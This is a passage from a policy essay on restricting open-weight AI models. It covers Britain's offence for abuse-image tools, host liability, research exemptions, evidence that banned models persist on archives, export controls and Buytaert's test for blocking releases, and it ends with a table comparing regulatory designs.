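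The Act became law on April 29, 2026, and the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) wrote that it would take effect on June 29. But the official text still marked section 72 as "prospective" in late July, meaning ministers had not yet brought it into force. The offence is therefore a useful example of how to write a ban, but there is no record yet of how well it works.

The offence covers tools designed for abuse, so an ordinary image model does not become illegal just because someone could misuse it. This avoids most of the overblocking that a test of capability would cause, but it leaves a large gap, since a general image model may be able to produce the same pictures. A purpose test would be much less useful for biological weapons, because hardly anyone publishes a model designed to make them, and the models that worry governments most are general ones with many legitimate uses.

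A host's liability would probably depend on what it knew. Under Britain's 2015 offence of possessing a paedophile manual, which the new Act amends, a host is not liable if it did not know it was storing one and removed it quickly after finding out. A hub with the same protection would not have to test every image model, but would have to act on a credible report. The new Act also makes it an offence to carry out certain internet activities intending to facilitate child sexual abuse. That could cover someone who runs a site for abusers, but not a hub that overlooks one bad upload.

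A ban on possession could also criminalize the people who test models to prevent abuse. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, the communications regulator Ofcom and the intelligence agencies have legal defences. A minister can also permit other organizations to possess these tools for purposes such as finding out what they can do. This narrow research exemption keeps the number of copies low, but a university group without permission could not do the same work without risking prosecution.

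The Act applies a similar approach to "nudification" tools, which make fake nude pictures of real people. According to the government's summary, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the Act criminalizes making, adapting or supplying these tools, and separately gives platforms 48 hours to take down intimate images shared without consent. In the United States, Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July 2026 to block a Minnesota law against nudification technology. Mike Masnick, who edits the technology site Techdirt and strongly dislikes both the tools and Musk, called the law "ridiculously overbroad" in a post collected in *strict scrutiny* (Masnick and Gellis, 2026). Even a ban on tools for one harmful purpose can cover lawful tools if legislators write it badly.

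### Whether banned models stay available

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, offer evidence that removing a model from mainstream services may achieve little, although all these designs assume that it has some effect. They searched eight hubs for image models whose descriptions advertised uses that major hubs prohibit or restrict, and found 23,947. Most were for sexual images, and many copied protected characters or styles. About 41% had copies on other sites, and about 12% remained accessible through an archive with no content policy after their original hubs had banned them. When one hub tightened its rules in April 2025, large numbers of models moved to the archive the next day.

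The 12% is a share of all the models that Wang and colleagues found, not of the models that hubs banned. A banned model that disappeared everywhere could not appear in their data, so the study shows that some bans fail but not how often.

The models were also mostly subject to the hubs' own policies. A legal ban that applied to archives and cloud storage would be harder to avoid, at least in countries that enforced it. The largest language models are more expensive to copy than image models. If traffic cost five cents per gigabyte, an archive would pay about $78 for each download of Kimi K3, or $78,000 for 1,000 downloads. Peer-to-peer sharing would spread that cost among the users.

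*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restrictions can make matters worse by pushing people toward foreign providers, smuggled chips and private copies that nobody monitors. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, compares three policies. Restricting models without offering an alternative drives the most activity out of sight. Combining restrictions with subsidized access to monitored clouds keeps more of it visible to auditors. Gomes prefers the third, which allows open weights but builds checks into the chips that run them.

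The evidence for this displacement is limited. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, a tiny share of Nvidia's sales but enough to hold more than 260 copies of Kimi K3. Gomes also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% of organizations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. That figure doesn't measure how many employees obey the rule, because an organization counts toward it even if only one employee breaks it.

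A ban still has some benefit unless most users move elsewhere. MacCarthy expects ordinary businesses to avoid a banned model even if it survives underground. No study has measured how many users of a banned AI model would move, but there is relevant evidence from piracy. The economist Brett Danaher and colleagues studied what British internet users did after courts ordered providers to block pirate sites. They found that blocking The Pirate Bay alone in 2012 mostly sent its users to other pirate sites, while blocking 19 major sites at once in 2013 reduced piracy and led more people to use legal services. By analogy, a rule that applied to every large hub would deter many more people than one hub's policy.

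How much harm a ban prevents depends on which people it stops. Suppose 10,000 people would misuse a model if they could get it with one click, and 100 of them are highly determined. If a ban stops 90% of the casual users but only 10% of the determined ones, 990 casual users and 90 determined ones remain. The ban prevents 89% of the harm if everyone does equal harm, but only 17% if each determined user does 1,000 times as much harm as a casual one.

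The case for enforcing a limit through hosts is therefore strongest for widespread, small-scale misuse such as fraud or abusive images, but most release limits aim to prevent rare catastrophes. Even so, a 17% reduction in the risk of a catastrophe could be worth a lot.

### Where export controls can work

Joe Khawam argued in Lawfare in September 2026 that export controls on open models work only at the right chokepoints. Existing American rules exempt software that has already spread widely, which suggests that a published file is not such a chokepoint. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, that exemption was a plausible defence even for Anthropic's Fable, which customers could use but not download. The exemption fits a downloadable model like Kimi K3 much better.

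A Biden administration rule of January 2025 made the same distinction. It would have required licences to export the unpublished weights of very large models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration abandoned it that May.

This leaves controls on the developer before it publishes, when it alone holds the weights, and on the chips and rented computing that people need afterwards. Such controls are less likely to disrupt harmless models on a hub, but they don't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing its own weights or an American from running a banned model at home.

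### Buytaert's test for blocking a release

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web-publishing system Drupal, would allow publication by default. In *Responsibility follows control*, written in July 2026, he argues that a government should block a release only if it has clear evidence that the answer to both of these questions is yes:

- Would the release make catastrophic harm much easier than it already is with closed models and other tools?
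- Would blocking the release meaningfully reduce that danger, instead of moving access to another country or website?

He used "catastrophic" to mean mass casualties or something similarly severe, not ordinary fraud or abuse. He had seen no public evidence that any open model had reached this threshold, but thought one eventually would.

Buytaert proposes rules short of a ban that would make each company responsible for what it controls. Developers would be responsible for testing, and companies that build products would be responsible for what those products are allowed to do. Distributors such as hubs would record where a model came from and check that its files are intact. He compares this to drunk-driving law, which punishes the driver but can also hold a bar liable for serving someone who was visibly drunk. Hubs could do their part fairly cheaply, and better records of each model's parent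 would make any later ban easier to apply.

His test would prevent nearly all the harm to openness described so far, because governments would seldom ban anything. It would also let some dangerous models through. Clear evidence may arrive only after release, when nobody can recall the weights.

A ban that displaces danger should also be judged by weighing the harm it prevents against what the public would lose without the model, not by the share of the danger that remains. If a release adds a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. A ban that prevented only a fifth of that would still reduce expected harm by $200 million a year, even though most of the danger had moved elsewhere.

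### How the designs compare

A legislature could combine several of these designs. Court review and published statistics, for example, would fit almost any release limit.

| Design | Costs it lowers | Enforcement it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Public list of banned files | Overblocking; developers' fear of a vague rule | High: altered copies stay online until the agency lists them |
| Liability after an official notice, with counter-notice | Precautionary removals; false complaints by competitors | Moderate: people can copy a model until the notice arrives |
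| Research exemption | Loss of safety and security research | Low with a few secure sites; high with many, since one leak is enough |
| Full exemption for non-commercial hosts | Legal risk for volunteers; dependence on large hubs | Very high: banned models have a legal home |
| Exemption for small hosts from everything except official notices | Most of the same costs | Low to moderate: small hosts do not look for banned models |
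| Prompt court review | Wrongful and secret bans; long delays | Low for a few models; higher if each derivative needs its own case |
| Published removal statistics | Hidden errors, favouritism and official pressure | Very low |
| Expiry date | Bans that outlast the danger | Low if the agency reviews each ban properly; high if it lets them lapse |
| Ban only on tools designed for harm, as in Britain | Overblocking of general models | Low for specialized abuse tools; very high for biological and cyber risks |
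| Export controls on unpublished weights, chips and rented computing | Removal of harmless models from hubs | High: no effect on foreign releases or domestic use |
| Buytaert's two-part test | Nearly all of them, because bans would be rare | High if clear evidence comes only after release |
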